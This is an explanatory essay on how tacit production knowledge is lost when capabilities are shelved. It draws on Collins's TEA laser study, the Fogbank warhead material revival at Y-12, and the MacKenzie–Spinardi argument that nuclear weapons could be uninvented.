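# Loss of Tacit Production Knowledge When Capabilities Are Shelved

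## What tacit production knowledge is and how shelving loses it

Production knowledge is everything a workforce needs to know to make a working product repeatedly. Some of it is recorded in drawings, specifications and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, held by people who learned it by doing the work or working alongside someone who did. An organisation shelves a capability when it stops the work but keeps some of the records, tools or prototypes for possible later use. The staff then find other jobs, retire and eventually die. Reviving the capability, which means getting it to do its job again, can therefore cost more and take longer than planned, even if every document has survived. Weapons programmes, shipyards and software departments have all had this problem. Anyone who shelved an AI defence (a tool, method or team meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from AI systems or their users)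 would face it too.

A published result may give little help to people trying to repeat the work, as a case from physics shows. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which expresses how slowly a vibrating crystal loses its energy. Western laboratories spent some years trying to repeat the measurements and succeeded only in the summer of 1999, about twenty years after the Russians. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to unwritten knowledge of how to make the measurement, which had not been passed on with the result. Nobody had shelved this technique, and the Western physicists could still ask people who had mastered it, whereas a team reviving a shelved capability often has nobody to ask.

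### Tacit and explicit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Polanyi (1962), a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. *Tacit Knowing* started from the observation that people know some things they cannot put into words. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance, for example, but may have no idea how she does it, or the wrong idea. Polanyi explained that a skilled person attends to the whole performance while relying on the many small movements and cues that make it up. If she turns her attention to those parts, she performs worse, as when a batsman looks at his bat and misses the ball.

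Polanyi granted that analysis can recover part of a skill, since motion studies identify some of the muscular acts involved and this helps in training. But a learner who has mastered these fragments must still find the knack of putting them together, and no instruction does that for him. This is why medical students have to learn diagnosis at the bedside, even though they can read the symptoms of every disease in a textbook. Polanyi thought the same held in industry. Beira (2026), in *Michael Polanyi and Technology*, quotes a passage from Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* on the manufacture of cloth and steel, where Polanyi found "unspecifiable know-how" that was essential to both the efficiency of the labour and the quality of the product.

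*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), gives a plainer definition that is more useful in practice. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that someone can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and hand over by impersonal means such as a document or a computer file. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people cannot effectively store or transfer it by impersonal means. Carrigan (2007) quotes the definition in full in *Learning to build the bomb*. MacKenzie and Spinardi also claim that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if designers stopped work and trained no successors.

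The words in brackets make this wider than Polanyi's notion, which concerned what people cannot put into words. MacKenzie and Spinardi also include knowledge that people could have put into words but never did. The difference matters a good deal to an organisation about to shelve a capability, because it can still write down that additional knowledge while the staff are there.

### The laser that nobody could build from paper

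The best-known evidence that written instructions fall short is a study of physicists copying a laser. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at a much higher gas pressure than its predecessors. It fires electrical pulses across the gas, each too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970. In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their members in depth and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

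Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve transfers he traced, somebody went to work at the source laboratory for a while. The informant's own experience mattered too. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. One British group made what was, as far as its members could tell, an exact copy of a working laser. It did not work, and they gave up, unable to say why.

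Collins later explained one of the causes in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wires are, and a physicist working from one naturally puts the laser's big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead from there to the top electrode is then too long, so its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change of current) is too high and the laser does not fire. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory had seen the awkward metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one like it.

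The people at the source often did not know what mattered either. A spokesman for the Canadian laboratory told Collins that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of their transformer, which everyone at the time thought insignificant, and that only previous experience had let him see this. Unimportant details could also seem essential. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group could not overcome the difficulties of making them. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Instructions can therefore leave out necessary conditions and present unnecessary ones as essential, and the reader has no way to tell which conditions matter.

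The study covered a dozen laboratories and one device, and Collins conceded that the field suited his thesis unusually well because it was new and few of its scientists had learned its skills as apprentices. He did not claim that building the device from published articles was impossible. A more serious complication is that scientists deliberately withheld some information. Respondents told Collins that early articles were written to claim priority and left out details, and that competing laboratories would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing more. Nearly fifty years later, he remembered the journals as having had very good information, which is hard to reconcile with his 1974 paper. In either case, readers failed to build the device from the articles, but Collins eventually distinguished failures caused by secrecy from those caused by the limits of language.

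### Relational, somatic and collective

Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that all his earlier writings conflated three kinds of tacit knowledge, which he calls relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it stays tacit because somebody is keeping it secret or an expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. Carrigan gives the example of Iranian engineers who had the materials for gas centrifuges and plenty of information about how to build them, yet a significant number of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually worked out that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands. At 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, the traces of sweat and skin left on the parts were enough to wreck a centrifuge. Wearing fabric gloves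 solved the problem. One line in a manual would have told them this, but they lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work finding it by trial and error.

Somatic tacit knowledge covers what bodies can do and their owners cannot describe, in the gloss that Chicago Reference gives in its notice of Collins's book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Polanyi's cyclist has it. In a factory, so does a welder who keeps the torch at the right distance and speed along a curved seam. Collins thinks that science could in principle spell this kind out, and sometimes engineers manage to build a machine that makes the skill unnecessary. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes how this went with the polymerase chain reaction, the standard method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction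 to work. Now laboratories buy a machine, and a newcomer needs training only on the machine. (Some of what those hands knew was probably relational too. Nobody sorted it at the time.)

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and its way of life, and Collins sees no foreseeable way to make it explicit. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Factory inspectors make similar judgements when they pass one scratched casing and reject another. They have learned which flaws are acceptable from colleagues and from customers' complaints.

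Collins insists that one craftsman usually has all three kinds of tacit knowledge, and that they feel the same to someone who lacks them, because people learn each kind by spending time with someone who has it. But shelving should affect each kind differently. An organisation can write down relational knowledge if somebody asks the right question in time. Somatic knowledge survives only in people who keep practising, though new people can regain it through practice. Collective knowledge is lost when the group disperses, and a new group will have to settle its own standards, which may not match the old ones.

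### What a revival may lack

Missing know-how is only one of the things that can hold up a revival. In listing what a country needs to build a nuclear weapon, Dennis names materials, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, computing power, money, a test site and institutions able to run a large project before he mentions tacit knowledge. The needs of a revival fall into six categories.

| What is missing | How it shows | Is it a loss of tacit knowledge? |
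|---|---|---|
| People | Veterans have left; recruits are slow to find and train | Yes, as far as the veterans knew things that nobody wrote down. A plain shortage of staff is not |
| Records | Drawings, data or code have vanished, or nobody can read them | No. This is a loss of explicit knowledge |
| Tools and plant | The owner has scrapped the machines or demolished the building | Mostly no, but a tool can have know-how built into it |
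| Parts and suppliers | A component is obsolete: no supplier makes it any longer | No, unless the supplier still wants to make it and has forgotten how |
| Permits and safety approval | Regulators now forbid a solvent or demand a new safety case | No |
| A way to tell whether the product is right | No test exists, or nobody can interpret the result | Sometimes. The judgement may have been tacit; the test equipment was not |

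The last heading is easy to overlook because the laser builders could easily tell whether they had succeeded. Collins told Physics Today that a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. He was also studying physicists who were building gravitational-wave detectors, and there he could not tell whether anybody had a working instrument, because the physicists themselves disagreed about it. Success may be similarly hard to judge with a revived product. If the old workforce knew a good batch by its colour, or by how it behaved in the next stage of production, their successors can follow every instruction and still not know whether they have succeeded.

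The sorting matters because different losses produce similar symptoms. Dennis judges that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a weapons programme, but that the programme will fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. Missing suppliers, demolished plants and bad management have much the same effect, and bad management can delay even a revival that lacks nothing on the list. Delays and high costs alone are therefore not evidence of lost know-how.

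One way to separate the causes is to imagine giving the job to a veteran, with the plant, parts and permits that the new team actually has. If the veteran would soon get it working, the new team lacks tacit knowledge; if not, something else is the cause. The laser study is persuasive because it comes close to making this comparison. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, most of which went on mirrors and ancillary instruments, and any laser laboratory would already have had instruments such as oscilloscopes. Collins notes that somebody who had built the simpler version of the laser before could build another in a few days, whereas competent physicists with similar equipment and the published articles could not build one. Production cases seldom allow such a clean comparison, because the plant has usually changed along with the people by the time production is revived.

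### Why nobody notices the loss

Lost skill shows up quickly on a running line. If the only person who can set a machine properly leaves, scrap increases and the foreman looks for the reason. A shelved line produces no scrap to reveal the loss. Polanyi's account suggests why nothing else reveals it: people know they have got the component acts of a skill right by performing the whole skill successfully. Without that performance, even someone who once had the skill lacks good evidence that she still does. Economists have measured how fast production experience fades in shipyards and aircraft plants, but they could do so only because the yards and plants had output to measure.

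A complete archive can still lack knowledge needed for production. An auditor can check that every drawing in the index is in its drawer, but not that the file is missing a sentence about gloves that nobody wrote. The people who made the drawings may not have known that it mattered. Collins observed that two scientists could discuss a laser at length while one or both remained unaware of whether any usable knowledge was passing between them. Asking veterans to review the file before they leave helps less than one would hope, because a veteran reads a thin instruction, fills in the rest from experience without noticing, and reports that the instruction is complete.

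Organisations can also lose know-how when it moves into equipment. Once a machine does a delicate step, staff have no reason to keep the skill it replaced, and nobody counts this as a loss while the machine runs. If the organisation scraps the machine after shelving the capability, it will need that skill to restart production, but its staff may have lost it years before the line closed.

The direct remedy is a rebuild test, in which people who did not build the capability try to restore it from what the organisation stored. The test takes money and skilled workers' time for a product that, by assumption, nobody currently wants, so it is easy to put off. Without one, the stored material is first tested when the organisation tries to revive the capability, perhaps decades later, when the people who could have mentioned the gloves may be dead.

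## Fogbank: remaking a warhead material after its plant was dismantled

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making it around 1990. When the government wanted more a decade later, the production line was gone, few records of the process existed and nearly everyone who had run it had left. The first refurbished warhead with new Fogbank came a year late. Much of the delay had causes other than lost knowledge, and the fault in the new material came from something the original workforce had apparently never known. The case is therefore only partly an example of a government forgetting how to make something, although it has become the standard one.

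Most public information about Fogbank comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009, GAO-09-385) is an unclassified summary of a secret report it finished that January. Fogbank's composition and its function in the warhead remain secret, but readers don't need them to follow what happened.

### How the line came to close

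Y-12 made Fogbank for the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on its Trident submarine missiles. The last W76 was built in 1989, and Y-12 then closed the building where it had made the material, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that now runs the warhead plants, dates the decision to end production and dismantle the facility to the early 1990s, before anyone was considering refurbishing the W76. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints NNSA's answers in full.

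The decision was less careless than it looks now, because the United States had until then replaced old warheads with new designs and had little reason to expect that it would need more of an old warhead's materials. Underground nuclear testing ended in 1992. Without tests, the country stopped developing new, untried designs and decided to keep its existing warheads indefinitely. In January 1996 the Energy Department started a programme to extend their lives by 20 to 30 years.

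Strictly speaking, the department abandoned Fogbank rather than shelving it. The only production facility that survived was a small pilot plant that had made test quantities. An organisation that expected to resume production would presumably keep better records, so the case may overstate how much knowledge is lost after deliberate shelving.

The W76 refurbishment began in 2000, and NNSA counted Fogbank among its highest risks from the start because the material was hard to make, Y-12 had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, almost all the staff with production expertise had retired or left, and the site needed a new plant. NNSA had a plan and, unlike many organizations reviving a shelved capability, knew in general terms what it lacked.

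### Three safeguards

NNSA planned to build a new Fogbank facility early, so that staff would have time to relearn the process before full production. During construction, they would test the process in the pilot plant. As a fallback, NNSA would develop an alternative material that was easier to make. GAO found that the agency had failed to carry out any of these measures effectively.

The new facility was the most important. NNSA judged that two years would be enough to test and perfect the process, so it wanted the plant running by March 2005, two and a half years before the first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007. It worked backwards from that date to schedule design and construction, and left no slack. Nobody had built a new manufacturing facility at Y-12 for 30 years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and to calibrate the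 instruments.

The contractor and NNSA also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied and how to interpret them. At a late stage, NNSA told the contractor to follow more conservative rules for nuclear facilities, which required, among other things, equipment that could withstand storms and earthquakes. According to The War Zone, NNSA's head told legislators in 2007 that the process used an extremely flammable cleaning agent.

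The manager of the W76 programme could do little about this, because Y-12 ran the construction project and reported to a site office outside the manager's authority. When the March 2005 date passed, the manager took the problem to NNSA headquarters, but it stayed unresolved. The plant started about a year late, which left half the planned time to relearn the process.

Part of this delay was also due to lost skills. GAO thought that the lack of recent experience in managing construction and applying safety guidelines had made problems more likely. A site that builds no plants for a generation gets worse at building them, and that skill would be easy to leave off a list of what is needed to make Fogbank.

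The pilot plant already existed, so running trials there mainly required funding. NNSA ran trials from 2000 to 2003, then moved the funds to higher-priority work, including the refurbishment of the W87 warhead and the B61 bomb. In 2004, expecting the new plant to be late, it funded some more trials. From this work, NNSA learned that certain techniques significantly affected product quality, and it adjusted the process. GAO concluded that NNSA could have learned more before the new plant opened if it had completed the full set of trials. Nobody has said publicly whether the full set would have exposed the fault that later spoiled the batches.

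NNSA considered an alternative material in 2000 but dropped the idea. Los Alamos, which designed the W76's nuclear components, did not have computer models good enough to show that a substitute would work exactly as Fogbank did. The Navy preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Yet in its report on the lessons of the W87, the first warhead it refurbished, NNSA had warned that past success at making something is often a poor reason to expect success the next time. It followed this advice in planning an early start for the new plant, but still relied on its past success when it dropped the alternative material.

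The reason based on computer models was much better, but it weakened as the models improved. By 2007 they were good enough to give more confidence in a substitute. Waiting usually makes a revival harder, but it can also bring better tools for judging the alternatives.

NNSA had a similar problem with the B61 bomb but solved it without relearning how to make a material. The bomb needed a plastic that the agency no longer made and at first thought it could reuse, but tests showed that the old plastic did not work properly under certain conditions. Trying to develop a better one added $11 million to the cost, and NNSA could not make a version that kept its shape and worked under all conditions. The tests were based on requirements from the 1960s, and the military no longer used some of the conditions. US Strategic Command, which reviews those requirements, told NNSA this two years after the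 review was due and took another two years, until March 2006, to change the requirement. NNSA could then use the old plastic, which it took from other B61s it was dismantling.

Stored material thus took the place of production knowledge. This worked partly because the government had cut the number of bombs to refurbish by about two-thirds. But such supplies run out, and the W76 programme was planning for many more warheads, about 2,000 according to a 2009 Los Angeles Times report.

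### The bad batches of 2007 and what they cost

In March 2007, about a year after the new plant opened, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank and could not produce usable material. The first refurbished warhead was due that September. NNSA launched an emergency effort, "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants. Despite this effort, NNSA postponed the first warhead to September 2008 and went back to the alternative material that it had dropped seven years earlier.

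Production finally worked in spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009). That August, officials visiting or managing Y-12 spoke to a local reporter, Frank Munger, about the first complete set of refurbished parts. They would not confirm that Fogbank had been the trouble. But the plant's federal manager described the problem as the "reconstitution of an old process", and NNSA's deputy head, William Ostendorff, said that people should not underestimate how hard it is to resume production many years after stopping it. The arms-control scholar Lewis (2008), in *W76 LEP Back on Track*, quotes both men. (LEP stands for life extension program.)

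GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, in three nearly equal parts:

| Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the problems in Fogbank production | $22 million |
| Developing the alternative material | $23 million |
| Keeping the Pantex plant on stand-by in fiscal year 2008 | $24 million |

Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, had none to assemble in September 2007 but still had to maintain its capability, including its technicians' skills. The largest expense was therefore keeping the Pantex team ready while it waited for Fogbank. The alternative material was only a backup. By August 2009, NNSA was still working to certify it and had already decided to continue using Fogbank in the W76.

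Many retellings of the case give a total cost of $92 million. That figure counts the $23 million for the alternative material twice, by adding it to a $69 million total that already includes it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) notes that the Washington Post gave $23 million as the cost of the new facility, whereas in GAO's accounts that was the cost of developing the substitute.

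Nor is $69 million the full cost of the revival. It covers the overrun and leaves out the construction of the new plant, the pilot plant trials and the two years of relearning that NNSA had planned from the beginning. On the other hand, it was small beside the whole programme, at roughly 2 per cent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA gave as the W76 baseline for fiscal year 2009. (GAO had little faith in the baseline, which had jumped from $2.1 billion to $6.2 billion and back to $2.7 billion within three years as the number of warheads and the accounting rules changed.)

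The delay also meant that the Navy had to move its planned start for putting refurbished warheads on submarines from April 2008 to April 2009, and replace ageing parts in the old warheads in the meantime. To finish by the original end date, NNSA planned to refurbish more warheads a year than it had intended, which left less room for another mistake.

The Navy did not get its warheads in April 2009 either. In May, the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that none had arrived, although NNSA had announced in February that the Navy had accepted the first one into the stockpile. A Pantex engineer told the newspaper that this warhead was in pieces in a production cell. Deliveries were now due in late autumn, which would put the programme about two years behind schedule. Readers could easily attribute the whole delay to Fogbank.

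It would probably be a mistake to blame Fogbank for both years of delay, because the evidence is much stronger for the first. *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (Lewis, 2009) argued that the later delay concerned the arming, fuzing and firing system, a different component that engineers can replace without a nuclear test. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, insisted that Fogbank was still to blame. NNSA's spokesman said that the agency had solved the Fogbank problem. He confirmed a small design fault in the arming system but denied that it had pushed deliveries beyond the autumn date. The reason for the second year's delay is therefore unclear.

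### An impurity that nobody had recorded

Los Alamos explained the bad batches in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained," a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. According to The War Zone, most of the people who had worked on the original process were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed it from historical records. The new plant then made Fogbank that was purer than the old material, which caused the problem.

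The original purification process had left behind an impurity that slightly altered the material's structure, and a later stage of production depended on that alteration. Nobody had tested for the impurity, controlled it or documented its role. Modern purification removed more of it, and the final product got worse.

Better records of the intended process would not have prevented this. Such records list the steps workers should carry out and the properties inspectors should check, so they would still have included the instruction to remove impurities. A later team with better methods would still have removed more of the impurity and thought this was an improvement. The original staff could have noted that some of it had to stay only if they had known that the product depended on it.

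From what Los Alamos published, no retired Y-12 worker could have told the new team about the impurity, but in the Iranian centrifuge case an experienced builder could have told the engineers about the gloves. Fogbank is closer to the TEA laser that worked because of its transformer. The laser's builders had met a necessary condition without knowing it was necessary.

The impurity's role is therefore hard to call tacit knowledge, because as far as anyone has shown, nobody knew about it. The old process had met the condition by accident every time it ran. Once Y-12 dismantled the line and the new team changed the purification, nothing ensured that the condition would be met, and no document or person could have warned the team.

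Even a veteran of the 1980s line, working in the new plant with modern purification, would probably have spoiled the same batches. She might have found the cause sooner, because some of the new team's production failures were similar to ones the original scientists had noted, and a person who had lived through those might have recognised them. She might also have objected to any change in a process she knew to be unpredictable. Both advantages are guesses, but written procedures seldom provide either.

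Other records would have been more likely than the instructions to show what had changed. If Y-12 had kept samples of good material from each stage of its process, or chemical analyses of what each stage produced, the new team could have compared its own output with them. The team could also have tried to reproduce the old purification exactly before improving on it. That is cheap to do in a pilot plant, so the interruption of the trials looks worse in hindsight.

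Once the team understood what the impurity did, it worked out the required concentration, added the impurity in a separate production step and monitored the level. Staff at Y-12 now deliberately control an impurity level that their predecessors got right by luck, so in this respect the revival left them with more explicit knowledge than the first workforce had. NNSA calls the new Fogbank "as good as, if not better than, the original product", on the evidence that it meets its design requirements. The Navy had trusted the original because of its record in nuclear tests, and new batches cannot acquire such a record while the United States does not conduct them.

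### Lost knowledge or bad management

In 2009, people disagreed over whether Fogbank showed a loss of expertise at all. GAO had written that NNSA "had lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". The Los Angeles Times went further, saying the delay appeared to support old fears that Cold War scientists were retiring and taking detailed knowledge of the bombs with them. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the newspaper he did not know how it had happened "that we forgot how to make fogbank".

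In answers from August 2009 that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted, NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". It argued that it had needed to create a production capacity from scratch and had met the difficulties anyone should expect with a complex material. It conceded that many of the experienced staff who had built the original capability had retired, which had complicated the work.

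NNSA had a reputation to protect, and it had been less categorical in December 2008, when it generally agreed with the findings in a draft of GAO's classified report. Still, the Los Alamos article gives the denial some support. The new team reconstructed a process from the records, and nobody had ever known the fact that was missing. But NNSA could not make usable Fogbank in March 2007, so it lacked production knowledge whether or not the recipe had been lost.

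The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that opposed building new warheads, blamed management. Its *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (June 2009) took GAO's report as proof that NNSA had terribly mismanaged the programme, not that it lacked technical expertise. Two months later the Center wrote more cautiously that poor planning and incompetence had "as much, if not more" to do with the problems than an untrained workforce or outdated facilities. The later claim is easier to defend, since GAO lists lost knowledge among the reasons Fogbank was a high risk.

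GAO mainly criticised management. It observed that the new plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the programme's, and thought that NNSA might have avoided the overrun by following its own plan. Congress had asked GAO to assess how well the agencies managed the work, so it was likely to find management faults, but the dates support its conclusion. The plant opened around March 2006 and produced good Fogbank from spring 2008, so relearning the process took about two years, the time NNSA had allowed. If the plant had opened in March 2005 and the work had gone at the same pace, good material would have been ready in spring 2007, a few months before the first warhead was due.

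By this estimate, lost knowledge accounts for much of the two years of work, which NNSA had foreseen, and management accounts for the warhead's one-year delay. The estimate is rough and could be wrong in either direction. Even veterans need some time to get a new plant running smoothly, so part of the two years was not due to lost knowledge. But the second year included Code Blue, when the laboratories and plants made Fogbank a priority. Without that emergency, the work might have taken so long that an earlier start would not have prevented the delay.

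### The argument over a new warhead

Fogbank had already become part of a larger political dispute over the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that NNSA wanted to build in place of several older types. In a 2007 briefing slide, which The War Zone connects with Fogbank, the agency listed replacing an expensive "specialty" material and removing the need for unique facilities among the new design's advantages. Lewis said the next year that NNSA officials had been happy to talk about Fogbank when they thought it might bring in money for the new warhead, but had since stopped talking about it.

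Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* describes the argument that followed, in which supporters of a new warhead claimed that changes in materials and the loss of knowledgeable workers would eventually make it impossible to keep refurbishing old ones. The group thought the Los Alamos article refuted this claim, because NNSA had only needed to give some emphasis to restarting production. That understates the work involved, which was an emergency effort across the weapons complex and still missed its date, but the group was right that the refurbishment went ahead with the original material. NNSA delivered the last of the refurbished W76s in 2018.

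GAO, by contrast, doubted that NNSA could manage designing and producing the new warhead if it could not follow its own procedures when refurbishing existing weapons. Congress had already withdrawn the warhead's funding in 2008, and President Obama formally cancelled the project the following year.

Since then GAO has used Fogbank as a warning about other materials. In March 2020 Allison Bawden, a GAO director, reminded Congress of the W76 delay while describing the explosives that future warheads would need, some of which NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993.

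## Nuclear weapon design after testing stopped: can a technology be uninvented?

Y-12 had to relearn how to make one material, but MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that a whole technology, nuclear weapons, could be uninvented even if its archives survived. The United States carried out its last nuclear test in 1992. The more than thirty years since then have been an imperfect trial of their argument, because the country kept its weapons and laboratories and spent heavily to avoid losing the technology.

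### The argument step by step

MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), sets out the argument in a chapter written with Spinardi. It has four steps:

1. Designing a nuclear weapon and making it work takes judgement that people acquire through practice and that nobody has managed to write down in full.
2. This judgement passes from person to person. If the practice stops for long enough (they suggest two generations) and no newcomers learn it, it dies with the last people who had it.
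3. The surviving drawings, reports and weapons do not amount to complete instructions, so a later team cannot simply copy them.
4. The team must therefore create the missing knowledge again, and there is no reason in principle why this should be easier than it was the first time.

Renewed development would then be closer to reinvention than to copying, and nobody could be sure that the new team had recovered the old skill rather than developed a different one. Similarly, archaeologists who have learned to knap flint cannot fully tell whether they work as Palaeolithic people did.

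Textbook physics would survive anything short of a social catastrophe, so the argument that the bomb can be uninvented depends on how much of weapon design the textbooks leave out. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi called the belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb "largely wrong". The chapter more cautiously describes its evidence as strongly suggestive but not conclusive.

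### What the designers said

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories about their work, keeping to unclassified matters. The designers said that computers had not replaced judgement, even though some simulation programs ran to a million lines. One thought the programs explained at best 95 per cent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50 per cent. A prediction of a weapon's power counted as pretty good if the test result came within 25 per cent of it. Designers therefore had to know which parts of a program to trust, and they learned this over years of comparing predictions with tests and working under older colleagues.

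A newcomer with the right physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, and another about seventy. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook but could not, because the subject was "too dynamic".

Production also relied on judgement. MacKenzie quotes an admission that the documentation had never been exact enough to ensure that a plant could reproduce a weapon, and that production workers learned to fill the gaps. Parts were also nicked and scratched, and throwing away every damaged one would have cost too much. The plants reported the damage to the laboratories, where designers decided which flaws mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore, one of the two design laboratories, handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon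 system.

Many of the interviewees wanted testing to continue, so they had a motive for saying that only testing could train a designer. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a test ban did not deny the need for judgement. Nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had an interest in defending their programs. This makes the testimony more believable, but the testimony applies best to the highly refined weapons that nearly all of the interviewees had worked on, which left little margin for error.

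The laboratories had already been through a short break in testing, when the United States voluntarily stopped for three years from 1958. Designers came to rely more on their computers, and towards the end some senior staff left. One interviewee remembered that people started to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". They lost that confidence after testing resumed, when one test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on the weapons. Three years is far too short for a skill to die out, but people had grown more confident just when they had fewer ways of checking themselves. Asking the staff of a shelved programme whether they could still do the job may therefore be of little use.

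### What later programmes had to do again

The first programme was harder than its physicists expected. The original staffing plan for Los Alamos provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from work that the government had first meant to do elsewhere, but much of it came from engineering that the physicists had expected to be routine.

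If documents were enough, a country that had them should have found the job much easier. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the programmes that followed:

| Country | Start | First test | Years taken | Personal contact with an earlier team | Began by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
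| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet Union took slightly longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, even though it had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and Stalin gave the work the highest priority. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, named 70 people he wanted for it, an official asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work.

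More than twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped to compile a manual from memory in the hope of avoiding all the labour of the first programme. But between them they had not worked on every part of that programme, and they could know what the finished product should be like without knowing how to make it. In 1944 Britain had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people, covering reactors as well as weapons. By 1952 the British programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone, and had given up on making an exact copy.

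The same history also contains good evidence against the argument. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, every overseas programme succeeded at its first test, and the Soviet, French and Chinese teams did so without extensive contact with anyone who had built a bomb before. Livermore's first tests failed even though it had access to all of Los Alamos's files, partly because it had deliberately tried something different. Other capable teams could evidently work out the first designers' unwritten knowledge for themselves in a few years.

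The number of years is hard to interpret as well. Each of these countries had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material while it worked on the design, and other parts of the British government were slow to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell from this record how long the design alone would have taken. They add that three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs took that step faster than the United States had, so tacit knowledge may matter less after the first success.

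Buying equipment did not remove the need for skill either. Iraq bought much of what it wanted from Western companies and searched the published literature thoroughly, but it had no weapon by the time of the 1991 Gulf War. According to the account that MacKenzie and Spinardi follow, the program's main weakness was "lack of skilled personnel". An Israeli air raid in 1981 also contributed to the delay by disabling Iraq's reactor and forcing the program onto a more difficult route.

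### Why a second attempt is easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their claim in several ways. Anyone trying to build nuclear weapons again would know that it can be done. Before 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced of this and did not spend on the American scale. The Soviet Union then went from a modest research effort to an all-out one that same year. A later team would also know which approaches had worked and would not have to pursue several at once. Some of the skills would survive in the nuclear power industry and in other military and civilian work. A country willing to settle for a crude weapon might also need less of the judgement that went into refined ones. Nobody is known to have tried this short cut in its simplest form, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule it out.

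These concessions weaken the fourth step most. There may be no reason in principle why recovering a skill should be easier than discovering it, but in practice there are at least three. MacKenzie and Spinardi's remaining claim is that the need for tacit knowledge would act like friction, slowing a revival down, perhaps for long enough that other countries would notice it. "Uninvented" seems too strong a word for a technology that could still be revived, only more slowly.

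### Thirty years without a test

The loss they feared began in the 1990s. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes how American interest in nuclear weapons fell after the Cold War. The armed services offered fewer incentives to make a career in the field, the laboratories struggled to fill senior posts, and staff had few opportunities to practise the full range of design and production skills. Congress was worried enough to order several studies, including a commission on how to recruit and keep experts.

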